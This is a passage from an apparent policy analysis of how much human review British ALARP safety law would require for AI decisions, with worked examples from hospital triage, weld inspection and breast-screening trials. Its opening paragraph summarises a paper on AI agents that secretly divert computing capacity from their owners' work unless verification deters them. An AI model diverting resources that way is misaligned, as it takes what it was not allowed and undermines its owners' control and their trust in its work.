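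*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing capacity from the work their owners want. Owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to the agents. If all firms verify more, however, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which partly undoes the improvement. More verification therefore doesn't always make people better off, although moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification can. This result depends on AI agents responding to profits, so it has little bearing on a system that misreads some scans.

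### An example with 100,000 patients

Suppose an AI system clears 100,000 patients a year as needing no further tests. It is wrong about 200 of them, and 2% of those die as a result. Reviewers would catch 60% of the errors and never overturn a correct decision, so w is zero. Each review costs £80. The VPF is £2 million.

Each uncorrected error does £40,000 of harm, which is 2% of the £2 million value of preventing a death. Reviewing everyone would correct 120 errors and prevent 2.4 deaths, a benefit worth £4.8 million. The review would cost £8 million, or 1.67 times the benefit.

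Now suppose the system's confidence scores identify a group of 10,000 patients who account for half of the errors. In this group, one decision in 100 is wrong, so a review is worth

0.01 × 0.6 × £40,000 = £240.

The other 90,000 patients account for the remaining 100 errors, or one error per 900 patients. Reviewing one of these patients is worth about £27 and costs three times that.

| Who decides, and how | Most it would spend on a review in the riskiest 10,000 | Most it would spend on a review in the other 90,000 | Review rate at £80 a review |
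|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bearing a quarter of the harm | £60 | £7 | 0% |
| Social optimum (F = 1) | £240 | £27 | 10% |
| ALARP with F = 2, each group separately | £480 | £53 | 10% |
| ALARP with F = 4, each group separately | £960 | £107 | 100% |

The firm reviews nobody, although reviewing the riskiest 10,000 patients would cost £800,000 and prevent £2.4 million worth of harm. It would review them voluntarily if it bore at least a third of the harm. When F is exactly 3, the cost of reviewing the larger group equals the limit, and any factor above 3 clearly requires full review.

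Being able to identify risky cases lets the organisation gain £1.6 million a year for society after paying the reviewers. Without that ability, it would know only that each review costs £80 and prevents £48 worth of harm on average, so at F = 1 it would review nobody. A rule that required 10% of cases to be reviewed without saying which ones would achieve much less. Reviewing 10,000 patients at random would prevent 0.24 deaths a year, compared with 1.2 if the riskiest 10,000 were reviewed.

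### Average against marginal tests

At F = 2, the answer depends on how the organisation groups the cases. An average test compares the total cost of reviewing everyone with the total benefit. It requires full review, because the cost of £8 million is below the limit of 2 × £4.8 million, or £9.6 million. A marginal test compares the cost and benefit of review separately for each group. It requires review of the riskiest 10,000 patients but not of the other 90,000, because each review costs £80 and the limit for that larger group is 2 × £27, or £54.

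The two tests give different results for 90,000 reviews that cost £7.2 million a year and prevent 1.2 deaths, or £6 million per death prevented. The average test combines them with the first 10,000 reviews, which prevent a death for every £667,000, so it understates what the 90,000 reviews cost per death prevented.

British guidance doesn't clearly choose between the tests. HSE expects a dutyholder to consider a precaution at separate locations once it has proved too expensive for the whole system. Applied to human review, this can add reviews for the riskiest patients after full review has failed the test. HSE doesn't say that a dutyholder may leave out the safer patients after full review has passed.

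Other parts of the same guidance favour the average test. HSE compares each option with the present situation and expects dutyholders to choose the safest option that passes. If nobody currently reviews the system's decisions, full review has a ratio of 1.67 and so passes at F = 2. Read literally, the guidance would then require full review, even though a tenth of the reviews would provide half of the benefit.

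ORR requires dutyholders to judge each activity individually, which suggests using the marginal test. The low-risk reviews would then fail at F = 2, however worthwhile the other reviews are.

The marginal test is better because the average test's result for a group of patients can change when nothing about those patients has changed. Suppose the hospital started using the system for another 200,000 patients who had almost no risk of a harmful error. Reviewing everybody would now cost £24 million for the same £4.8 million benefit, a ratio of 5. The average test would stop requiring full review of the original 100,000 patients just because the hospital had added low-risk patients to the total.

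HSE is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors and could settle the question. Until it does, an organisation that reviews only its riskiest cases should explain why it rejected the average test.

The marginal test also needs reliable risk estimates. When Yu and colleagues moved their salmon model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A check for unfamiliar conditions flagged every day at every station. If reviewers made no mistakes, reviewing every day would be the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. An organisation that brings an AI system to a new hospital may need to review every case at first, then fewer once it has local evidence about which cases are safe.

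### Which factor applies to these patients?

If the system assesses each patient once a year, the 90,000 safer patients each have a 1 in 45,000 yearly risk of dying because of an AI error. If HSE's factor for the public rises in a straight line from 2 at a risk of 1 in a million to 10 at 1 in 10,000, it is 3.7 for these patients. If it instead rises by the same amount each time the risk doubles, it is 7.4. Both factors are above 3, so either would require full review.

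Under the railway industry's reading of *Edwards*, the minimum would probably stay at 10% if the hospital had good error data. The choice of reading therefore changes the hospital's yearly spending by £7.2 million.

The riskiest 10,000 patients each have a 1 in 5,000 yearly risk of death from an AI error. This is twice HSE's upper limit for the public, so the hospital could not normally use cost to justify leaving the risk that high. Reviewing these patients would reduce the risk to 1 in 12,500, which is just inside the limit. If reviewers caught only 20% of the errors, the risk would be 1 in 6,250, and the hospital would need another precaution or would have to stop the system from clearing these patients. A regulator might accept a higher limit for these patients, because they benefit from the service themselves.

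### Changing the detection rate and the value of a death

The table shows the calculation repeated with a detection rate of 20%, with a VPF of £10 million, and with both changes. The ratios are cost divided by benefit, and the review floors come from the marginal test.

| Inputs | Ratio, riskiest 10,000 | Ratio, other 90,000 | Ratio, everyone | Floor at F = 1 | Floor at F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
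| Original example | 0.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate 20% | 1 | 9 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| VPF £10 million | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 100% | 100% |
| Both changes | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 10% | 100% |

With a detection rate of 20%, full review would prevent only 0.8 deaths a year. Reviewing the riskiest group would exactly break even, so raising the cost of a review from £80 to £81 would reduce the floor at F = 1 to zero. At F = 2, even the average test would no longer require full review. With a VPF of £10 million and the original detection rate, full review would be worth its cost without any disproportion factor, and even the firm that bears a quarter of the harm would review the riskiest 10,000 patients.

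The VPF matters most in this comparison because it varies by a factor of five, while the detection rate varies by a factor of three. Inputs with wider plausible ranges matter more because the formula multiplies q, d and H together, so halving any of them halves the benefit when w is zero. The disproportion factor ranges more widely still, from 1 to 10, but choosing it is a legal judgement rather than an estimate.

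The detection rate still deserves most of the organisation's attention, because a hospital can measure how many errors its reviewers catch and try to catch more, even though it can't settle the dispute about the VPF. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to test AI agents together with the people who oversee them, treats the success of review as something to measure or state as an assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

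The detection rate may also differ between groups. Reviewers of the safer patients would see one error in every 900 cases and might stop looking carefully. If reviewers caught 60% of the errors in the riskiest group but 20% in the safer group, the ratio for the safer group would be 9. Neither 3.7 nor 7.4 would then be enough to require full review.

When an AI system chooses the cases for review, its ability to find errors also limits the benefit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The AI flagged 80% of the errors it could detect, and reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors among the flagged cases. Reviewing flagged cases alone allowed 17 jurisdictions to reach the simulation's target when the reviewers' correction rate was lowered to 60%, and 21 when it was raised to 100%. Adding ordinary review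 of unflagged cases raised these numbers to 24 and 27, because people could find some errors that the AI had missed.

These uncertainties weaken a refusal based on a narrow margin. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE would not accept the hospital's ratio of 3 for the safer patients as a compelling reason to refuse at F = 2. The hospital would need a ratio above 6, or evidence that its estimates were already cautious.

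### Cheaper precautions than review

ALARP covers every practicable precaution, so an organisation has to consider other precautions as well as human review. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn circular on major chemical hazards, reduced ALARP to two questions for the operator, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" For an AI system, answers to the first question might include a better model, a second model that checks the first, or a different threshold for clearing a patient.

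Changing a threshold can cost very little. In the salmon study, Yu and colleagues assumed that missing a dangerously warm day cost 100 times as much as a review, and a false alarm three times as much. The savings they report imply that the unadjusted model cost the equivalent of about 2.6 reviews a day. A threshold that allowed for the high cost of missed days reduced this to 0.596 without human review. The best review policy, which sent low-confidence predictions to a perfect reviewer, reduced it to 0.416.

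Review seems to save about 2.2 a day compared with the unadjusted model, but only 0.18 compared with the model after its threshold has been improved. Improving the threshold alone would therefore provide about nine-tenths of the apparent benefit. Two other policies, which reviewed 55% and 75% of days, cost more than the improved threshold alone. The costs were illustrative and the reviewers simulated, so the exact figures won't carry over to a hospital. But a hospital that tests review on a badly adjusted system could overstate the value of review in the same way.

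The order of the precautions matters in the patient example too. Suppose a second model could check all 100,000 decisions for £1 each and correct 70% of the errors in both groups, without causing any new ones. It would prevent 2.8 deaths for £100,000, more than full human review would prevent for £8 million. If reviewers then caught 60% of the 60 remaining errors, a review would be worth £72 in the riskiest group and £8 in the other. The test would no longer require any human review at F = 1, would require 10% at F = 2, and would require full review only if F were at least 10.

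An average test would give a very different result for the combination. The second model and full human review would together cost £8.1 million and correct 176 errors, a benefit of about £7 million. The ratio of cost to benefit is only 1.15, so the package would pass easily at F = 2, even though the human reviews would add just £1.4 million of benefit for their £8 million. HSE's former instructions to inspectors of major-hazard sites called for comparing every option or combination with the same baseline. Read literally, they would let a very poor precaution pass because it was combined with a very good one. To avoid this, the organisation should also check what each part adds to the rest.

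A second model is less useful if it shares the first model's blind spots, and Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence for this reason. In the patient example, the second model needs to correct only three errors a year to be worth £100,000, so the hospital should probably use it anyway. But the hospital should test the two models together before it reduces human review on the assumption of a 70% success rate. The errors that get past both models may also be harder for people to spot, which would lower the reviewers' detection rate.

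Buying a better model may also be better than adding a checker. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, found that the cheaper Claude Haiku followed by an AI reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as Claude Sonnet working alone and took 3.2 times as long. No errors escaped from either arrangement, but the test covered only 20 sets of documents, so it is better evidence about cost than about safety. It also provides no direct evidence about human reviewers.

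### *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*

The closest published method comes from Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* Three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. They define the risk of using a model as the average harm from its outputs:

R = sum of Pr(s) × Pr(o | s) × I(s, o).

Here s is the true situation, o is the model's output, Pr(o | s) is the chance of that output in that situation, and I is the cost when it occurs. The organisation calculates R for each way of working and chooses the one with the lowest R.

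Their example is a model that checks X-ray images of welds for three kinds of defect: cracks, porosity (small holes) and lack of penetration, where the weld metal doesn't go deep enough. In a test on 246 images, it classified two of the 64 cracked welds and seven of the 45 porous ones as sound. An inspector charges £350 per image. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000, while a failure from the worst type of defect costs roughly £100,000 on average.

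Di Francesco and colleagues compared having an inspector examine every image, having the model decide alone, and a hybrid in which an inspector checks only the images where the model reports a crack or lack of penetration.

| True state of the weld | Inspector | Model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracked | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porous | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
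| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds because the inspector prevents unnecessary repairs, but the inspector is cheapest for every type of defect. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is better when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

The hybrid costs more than the model alone for cracked welds because it sends the wrong cases for review. The inspector never sees an image that the model has classified as sound, so the organisation pays to confirm the cracks that the model found but doesn't find the ones it missed. The equivalent mistake in the patient example would be to review only the patients whom the system had flagged as ill.

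The method's strengths are that it includes the cost of unnecessary repairs, allows for uncertainty about the model's error rates, and estimates the value of further testing. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, perfect information about the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107.

It also leaves out much of what is needed to set a minimum amount of human review. Di Francesco and colleagues assume a perfect inspector, though they call this unrealistic and say the method can include inspectors' errors. They compare three fixed ways of working instead of calculating a review rate, and they put a general money value on failures without a separate VPF for deaths.

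The method differs most from *Edwards* in having no disproportion factor. Under this method, risk is ALARP once further verification would cost more than it is worth, which is the rule with F = 1. If the harm from failures were multiplied by 2, an inspector would have to examine every weld unless at least about 92% were sound, compared with 84.5% in the published calculation. On a project where 90% of welds are sound, the published method would lead to the hybrid, while a regulator who applied a factor of 2 would require the inspector to see every image.

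## What does the calculation give for AI in breast cancer screening?

Few uses of AI have better data for this calculation than breast cancer screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In Britain the two work independently and a third reader settles disagreements (Vargas-Palacios, Sharma and Sagoo, 2023, *Cost-effectiveness requirements for implementing artificial intelligence technology in the Women’s UK Breast*). An AI system can replace one of the two readings for most women. The question is whether the ALARP test would require a programme to keep the second human reading.

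### The MASAI trial

The main evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, with two radiologists and no AI, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the Transpara system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the riskier images, marks around suspicious areas. They made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

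*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

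| Result | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

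Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have made the woman ill. But most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, with no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer (cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue).

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed, but they can't claim that it reduces interval cancers.

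MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI does at least as well as two without it. The trial gave radiologists AI and removed most of the second readings at the same time, so it doesn't measure what a second radiologist would add when AI is used. The removed readings might still have found some cancers. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the lead author does not think the study supports replacing health professionals with AI.

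### The British evidence

British researchers have tested a Google AI system in NHS screening, using data from 175,000 women. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that the AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the comparison group. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* identifies that comparison as a single human reader. Using the AI as one of the two readers cut reading time by about a third. In the retrospective part of the evaluation, the AI read old images and could not affect anyone's care.

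EDITH, a randomised British trial, has just begun. NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports that recruitment started at Cambridge on 23 November 2026. The trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, divided by clinic day into three equal groups, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025). In one group, two people read the images. In another, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI sorts the images first, and two people read only those it rates as more likely to show cancer. Recruitment should end in late 2028.

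No group in EDITH gets AI and two human readers for every woman, so it won't directly measure what the second reader adds either.

### What a second reader adds to AI

An earlier Swedish study, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023), did measure this. Two radiologists and an AI system separately read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would have found.

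| Who reads | Cancers found | Women recalled who had no cancer | Cases discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 | 615 | 3,162 |
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,379 | 4,104 |
| AI and one radiologist | 261 | 1,295 | 4,972 |
| AI and two radiologists | 269 | 1,447 | 6,002 |

With AI in use, the second radiologist found eight more cancers, or one for every 6,900 women. Six of the eight were invasive, and only one of those six was larger than 2 cm or had reached the lymph nodes. Having the second radiologist also led to 1,030 more discussions and 152 more recalls of women who had no cancer.

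A second reader is worth more without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. With AI, a second reader finds only 0.14 more per 1,000, about a third as many, presumably because the AI finds most of the cancers that the second reader would have caught.

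### The cost of a reading and the harm of a late diagnosis

Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At an assumed £150 an hour, each reading costs £3. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital* implies a lower cost of about €1.75, or £1.50. The British cost could be higher than £3, because Britain is short of radiologists and time spent on second readings delays other patients' scans. The calculation below therefore uses costs from £1.50 to £10 per reading.

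The health loss from a delayed diagnosis is harder to estimate because none of these trials measured it. The calculation requires it in QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Two rough estimates are possible.

- In the Swedish cost model, AI-supported screening every two years from age 40 to 74 gains 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women, who have about 17,000 mammograms between them. If AI finds extra cancers at the rate seen in MASAI, that is about 24 more cancers, or 0.45 QALYs each.
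- NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* credits 2.1 million screenings a year with preventing about 1,300 deaths. If screening finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it prevents one death for every 13 cancers found. If each prevented death is worth 8 QALYs after discounting, each cancer found is worth about 0.6 QALYs.

Both depend on assumptions, but they agree well enough to use 0.5 as a central value. The true figure for the second reader's cancers could be lower, because only one of the eight was an advanced invasive cancer.

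A false recall also does harm, mainly through anxiety. The calculation uses an assumed loss equivalent to one day of full health for each false recall.

### The cost per QALY

For the 55,581 women in the Swedish study, the second reader's readings would cost about £167,000. If each discussion takes two radiologists five times as long as a reading, the extra discussions add £31,000. The 160 extra recalls (152 false alarms and eight cancers) add £35,000, at the £220 per recall implied by the Swedish cost model. The total is £233,000.

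The eight cancers are worth 4 QALYs, and the 152 false recalls lose about 0.4. The second reader therefore gains about 3.6 QALYs, at

£233,000 ÷ 3.6 = about £65,000 per QALY.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Central value | Range tested | Cost per QALY over that range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found | 8 | 3 to 16 | £215,000 to £31,000 | Measured; the range allows for chance |
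| Cost of a reading | £3 | £1.50 to £10 | £37,000 to £194,000 | Assumed |
| QALYs gained per extra cancer | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1 | £197,000 to £31,000 | Assumed |
| Loss from a false recall | 1 day | 0 to 5 days | £58,000 to £121,000 | Assumed |
| Cost of a discussion | 10 readings | Changes with the cost of a reading | Included above | Assumed |
| Cost of a recall | £220 | Not varied | £65,000 | Derived from the Swedish cost model |

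If every input takes its most favourable value, the second reader costs about £8,000 per QALY. If every input takes its least favourable value, the false recalls do more harm than detecting the extra cancers does good. With all other inputs at their central values, the second reader also does net harm once a false recall takes the equivalent of about ten days of full health from a woman. No disproportion factor could require a second reader when the net effect on health is harmful.

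The Swedish cost model's totals suggest that each extra cancer found saves around €2,500 on later treatment, which would take about 7% off the £233,000.

Without AI, and with the same costs, the 0.44 extra cancers found per 1,000 women would put the cost of the second reader at just under £20,000 per QALY. The second reader may therefore have been worth paying for before AI was introduced. In the earlier patient example, a cheap second model likewise removed most of the case for human review.

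### Health-service thresholds and safety values

Whether £65,000 per QALY is too much depends on which British benchmark is used. Health economists often use £20,000. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to buy, long used £20,000 to £30,000, and in December 2025 the government announced a rise to £25,000–£35,000 for new medicines. The Treasury values a year of life at £60,000. HSE values a prevented death at £2.264 million, or about £94,000 per year of life if a woman of 63, the median age at diagnosis in the study by Dembrower and colleagues, has 24 years left.

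The table multiplies each value by three disproportion factors. The programme would have to keep the second reader wherever the limit is above £65,000.

| Value of a QALY | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (health economists) | £20,000: no | £60,000: no | £200,000: yes |
| £35,000 (top of NICE's new range) | £35,000: no | £105,000: yes | £350,000: yes |
| £60,000 (Treasury) | £60,000: no | £180,000: yes | £600,000: yes |
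| £94,000 (HSE) | £94,000: yes | £282,000: yes | £940,000: yes |

Counting deaths instead of years widens the gap further. At £20,000 per QALY, preventing a breast cancer death that would have lost 8 QALYs is worth £160,000. HSE would value preventing the same death at 14 times as much, before applying any disproportion factor or doubling the value because the cause was cancer. On the rough estimate above, the eight cancers credited to the second reader represent about 0.6 prevented deaths. At HSE's value, that is worth £1.4 million, six times the second reader's cost.

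Unlike HSE's figure, a health-service threshold is meant to reflect what the NHS could achieve by spending the same money on other patients. At £20,000 per QALY, the £233,000 spent on second readings could gain nearly 12 QALYs elsewhere, compared with 3.6 in screening.

The health-service threshold is therefore the better guide for a publicly funded programme. The safety value is easier to defend for a private screening company that would otherwise keep the savings.

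British modelling supports the same conclusion. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast* simulates a cohort of 100,000 women invited to screening at age 50. Two human readers plus AI gained the most QALYs per woman but weren't cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY, whereas one human reader plus AI was cost-effective compared with standard screening.

### Which women should get a second reader?

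The £65,000 is an average over all the women screened, and a marginal test would look separately at groups with different risks. Lång and colleagues counted the cancers at each AI risk score among MASAI's first 80,000 participants. In the AI group, screening found six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, 30 among the 6,351 with scores of 8 or 9, and 208 among the 2,875 with a score of 10.

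At £3 a reading and 0.5 QALYs per cancer, a second reader has to find one extra cancer in every 3,333 readings to meet a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, leaving aside discussions and recalls. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, the second reader would have to find about nine extra cancers, which is very unlikely given that the first reader found six. Among those with scores of 8 or 9, the second reader would have to find two on top of 30, which is possible. Among those with a score of 10, one on top of 208 would be enough. MASAI's rule of keeping two readers for a score of 10 therefore looks sensible, and the main doubt is about scores of 8 and 9.

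With a factor of 10, one extra cancer among the 30,464 low-risk women would justify reading all of their images twice. The existing data cannot rule out one extra cancer.

The same calculation can be applied to the first human reader. In the study by Dembrower and colleagues, adding one radiologist to AI alone found 15 more cancers but caused 680 more false recalls. On the assumptions above, the first radiologist costs about £66,000 per QALY, almost the same as the second. In the British model, AI alone is the most cost-effective choice. Its estimated yearly net benefit for the 163,016 women first invited in 2024 is £26.29 million, of which £26.01 million is money saved. The remaining £280,000 equals 14 QALYs at £20,000 each, so the case for AI alone is almost entirely financial.

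That is a weak basis for removing the last human reader, given how uncertain the health effects are. A radiologist also uses information that isn't in the image. In MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 followed symptoms that the women had reported themselves. (Withdrawing a precaution already in place also raises a separate legal question.)

### The missing measurements

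At a health-service threshold of £20,000 per QALY and a factor of 1, the programme would not have to keep a second reader for everyone. This conclusion is fairly robust, because no single change in the table of inputs brings the cost per QALY below £31,000. Two favourable changes together could reverse it. If the second reader really finds 16 extra cancers and each is worth a full QALY, the cost per QALY falls to about £15,000. At a factor of 3, the limit is £60,000, which is so close to the central estimate that a small change in almost any input could reverse the answer.

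The most useful missing measurement is the number of cancers that only the second reader finds, because the present estimate depends on eight women at one hospital with one AI system. A trial with separate groups of women would need more than three million in each to detect such a small difference reliably. Comparing several readings of the same image costs far less. EDITH's researchers already plan to test AI systems on stored mammograms near the end of the trial. If they ran the AI on the images of the roughly 220,000 women with two human readers, they could count the cancers that the second reader caught but the first reader and the AI both missed. At the Swedish rate they would find about 32, which would narrow the estimate's range a lot.

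They would also need to know how much those women gained from an earlier diagnosis, since the QALY figure affects the result about as much as the number of cancers. EDITH will follow its participants for several years, but some effects on survival will take longer to appear.

Most organisations that use AI have much less evidence for this calculation than breast screening programmes do. In screening, a biopsy soon shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers that screening missed. Programmes make millions of similar decisions, and two people checked each one before AI was introduced, so researchers could compare AI with that practice. A lender that refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan, so it can't count its AI system's wrong refusals, let alone the share that a reviewer would catch.

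## May an organisation remove reviewers it already has?

Breast screening programmes already employ the second radiologist, so their decision is whether to keep that reviewer. Many organisations will be in the same position, because when they introduce an AI system, the people who used to make the decisions are often still there to check them. Most disputes about human review are therefore likely to be about cutting it.

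An organisation that wants to drop a precaution can apply the ALARP test in reverse, arguing that the removal is justified because the saving far exceeds the value of the added risk. Safety specialists call this "reverse ALARP".

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example reviews all 100,000 patients whom its AI system clears. If it stopped reviewing the 90,000 safer ones, it would save £7.2 million a year and expect 1.2 more deaths, a saving of £6 million per additional death. That is three times the £2 million value of preventing a death used in the example. With a disproportion factor of 2, a hospital that had never reviewed these patients would not have to start. It is less clear that a hospital already reviewing them may stop.

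### What regulators accept

The offshore industry's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (Oil & Gas UK, 2014) rejects reverse ALARP outright. Its example is a safety measure that has stopped working on an installation with a short life left. Oil & Gas UK expects the operator to repair the measure, even though this may cost far more than the remaining risk reduction is worth. Its reasoning is that the operator has to meet good practice, and the measure must be good practice because somebody installed it in the first place. The exception is when the original reason for the measure has changed, for example because the hazard has been removed.

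The fact that an operator installed a measure is a weak reason to conclude that it must be good practice. The operator may have misjudged the risk or wanted to be unusually careful.

HSE is less absolute and lets dutyholders relax their precautions when circumstances change, if the risk is still ALARP afterwards. Its instructions to inspectors of major-hazard sites say that this will be exceptional. HSE's two examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a significant fall in the number of people at risk.

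Once the hospital had stopped the reviews, restarting them would cost three times the benefit, so at a disproportion factor of 2 the risk would arguably still be ALARP. But the only change in circumstances is that the hospital wants to save money, which is nothing like either of HSE's examples.

The nuclear regulator's current guide for inspectors, ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, says that ONR won't usually accept less protection than current good practice provides, though it doesn't use the term "reverse ALARP". ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to improve an old facility, typically if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and no more than ten years away. That concession covers improvements a site never made, not precautions it wants to remove. ONR also generally rejects the argument that a risk is acceptable solely because it will be brief. On that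 approach, a hospital that suspended review for a summer because it was short of staff would have to justify the suspension by more than its short duration.

Australia's rail safety regulator, ONRSR, has published the most detailed position. Australian rail law also requires safety "so far as is reasonably practicable" and refers to gross disproportion, but ONRSR's views don't bind anyone in Britain. *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) gives four grounds on which a railway might remove a precaution. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

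| Ground for removal | Possible equivalent for human review |
|---|---|
| The precaution now costs much more to maintain | Reviewers' wages have doubled |
| Other precautions now do much of its work | A second model corrects most of the errors |
| It interferes with another precaution | Doctors check the AI system's advice less carefully because they expect a reviewer to do it |
| It was never necessary to meet the legal test | The reviews always cost more than the disproportion factor required |

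The last ground contradicts Oil & Gas UK's reasoning, and under it the hospital could stop at a factor of 2. The first ground comes with a warning that the railway may have to find a new precaution instead of accepting more risk.

ONRSR would not, however, accept a railway dropping a precaution to raise its profits without considering whether the precaution is still reasonably practicable. It also would not accept one company relaxing its precautions at another's expense without a documented agreement. An AI supplier would be doing something similar if it stopped checking its system's outputs and left the job to its hospital customers.

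### Is losing a precaution worse than never having it?

One reason to make removal harder is that people usually want more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it. In the 1997 British interviews, the average compensation people wanted for a road injury was 6.4 times what they would pay for a cure. A hospital that removes reviewers takes away protection its patients already have, so the compensation they would want looks like the right measure.

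Multiplying the official value by 6.4 would go too far, however. The researchers had already set the injury's value at about twice what people would pay, so the compensation was only 3.2 times the value they set. Multiplying the £2 million value of a prevented death by 3.2 gives £6.4 million. The 1.2 extra deaths would then be valued at £7.7 million, slightly more than the £7.2 million saving, and the hospital would have to keep the reviews even at a factor of 1. At a factor of 2, it would have to keep them if the value rose to just £3 million.

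The argument depends on who counts as losing something. Many of next year's patients may be new to the hospital, and some current ones may not know that anyone checks the system. The argument is much stronger if the hospital promised patients that a doctor would look at every decision. The hospital should also avoid counting the same concern twice. If it chose a factor of 2 because others impose the risk on patients, that factor already covers some of what the higher value is meant to capture.

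If the rules for adding and removing reviewers differed permanently, identical patients would also be treated differently. If two hospitals had the same AI system and the same kinds of patients, but only one began with full review, that hospital would have to spend £7.2 million a year that the other could keep. Hospitals that foresaw this would avoid starting reviews they might want to stop, even though full review is often sensible when a system is new.

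Another reason is that part of the cost of an existing precaution is sunk, so the organisation can't get it back. Once a factory has paid for a machine guard, removing it saves little more than maintenance. This reason is weaker for reviewers, because most of their cost is next year's wages. In the hospital example, the reviews of the safer patients pass the test at a factor of 2 only if each costs no more than about £53 to continue. So a third of the £80 cost of a review would have to be money that the hospital couldn't save by stopping, such as past spending on recruitment and training.

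Redundancy payments, and the cost of rebuilding the team if removing the reviewers turned out to be a mistake, would reduce the saving further. But all of these costs fit into the ordinary ALARP calculation, so they give no reason for a separate rule about removal.

Existing practice can also set the legal standard. If reviewing every case is relevant good practice, HSE won't accept a cost-benefit argument for stopping unless the replacement is unequivocally at least as effective. This restriction doesn't apply if the hospital does more than good practice requires. ONR tells its inspectors that "good" means good enough to make the risk ALARP, and that the law doesn't demand the best practice available.

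The objection to all three reasons is that they could keep outdated precautions in place. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which claims that safety standards only ever tighten, blamed rigid use of good practice for "excessive nugatory effort and the stifling of innovation", as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The hospital's reviews prevent 1.2 deaths a year, so "nugatory" would be too strong a word for them, but the same £7.2 million could prevent 3.6 deaths a year if other treatments were available at £2 million per death prevented.

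A better reason for caution is that human review produces the evidence about the AI system's mistakes. A hospital that reviews every case can count the errors its staff correct. If it stops, it may never learn that the error rate has risen, and it will lose its trained reviewers. This is a reason to ask for better evidence before removing review than before declining to add it, but not to require the hospital to permanently spend more per death prevented.

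### When the AI system improves

Suppose the disproportion factor is 4, so the hospital has to review the 90,000 safer patients. A new version of the AI system then cuts the errors among them from 100 a year to 50. If reviewers still catch 60% of the errors, they now prevent 0.6 deaths a year for the same £7.2 million. The cost is now six times the benefit, up from three times. That is above the factor of 4, so the hospital could make a good case for stopping the reviews.

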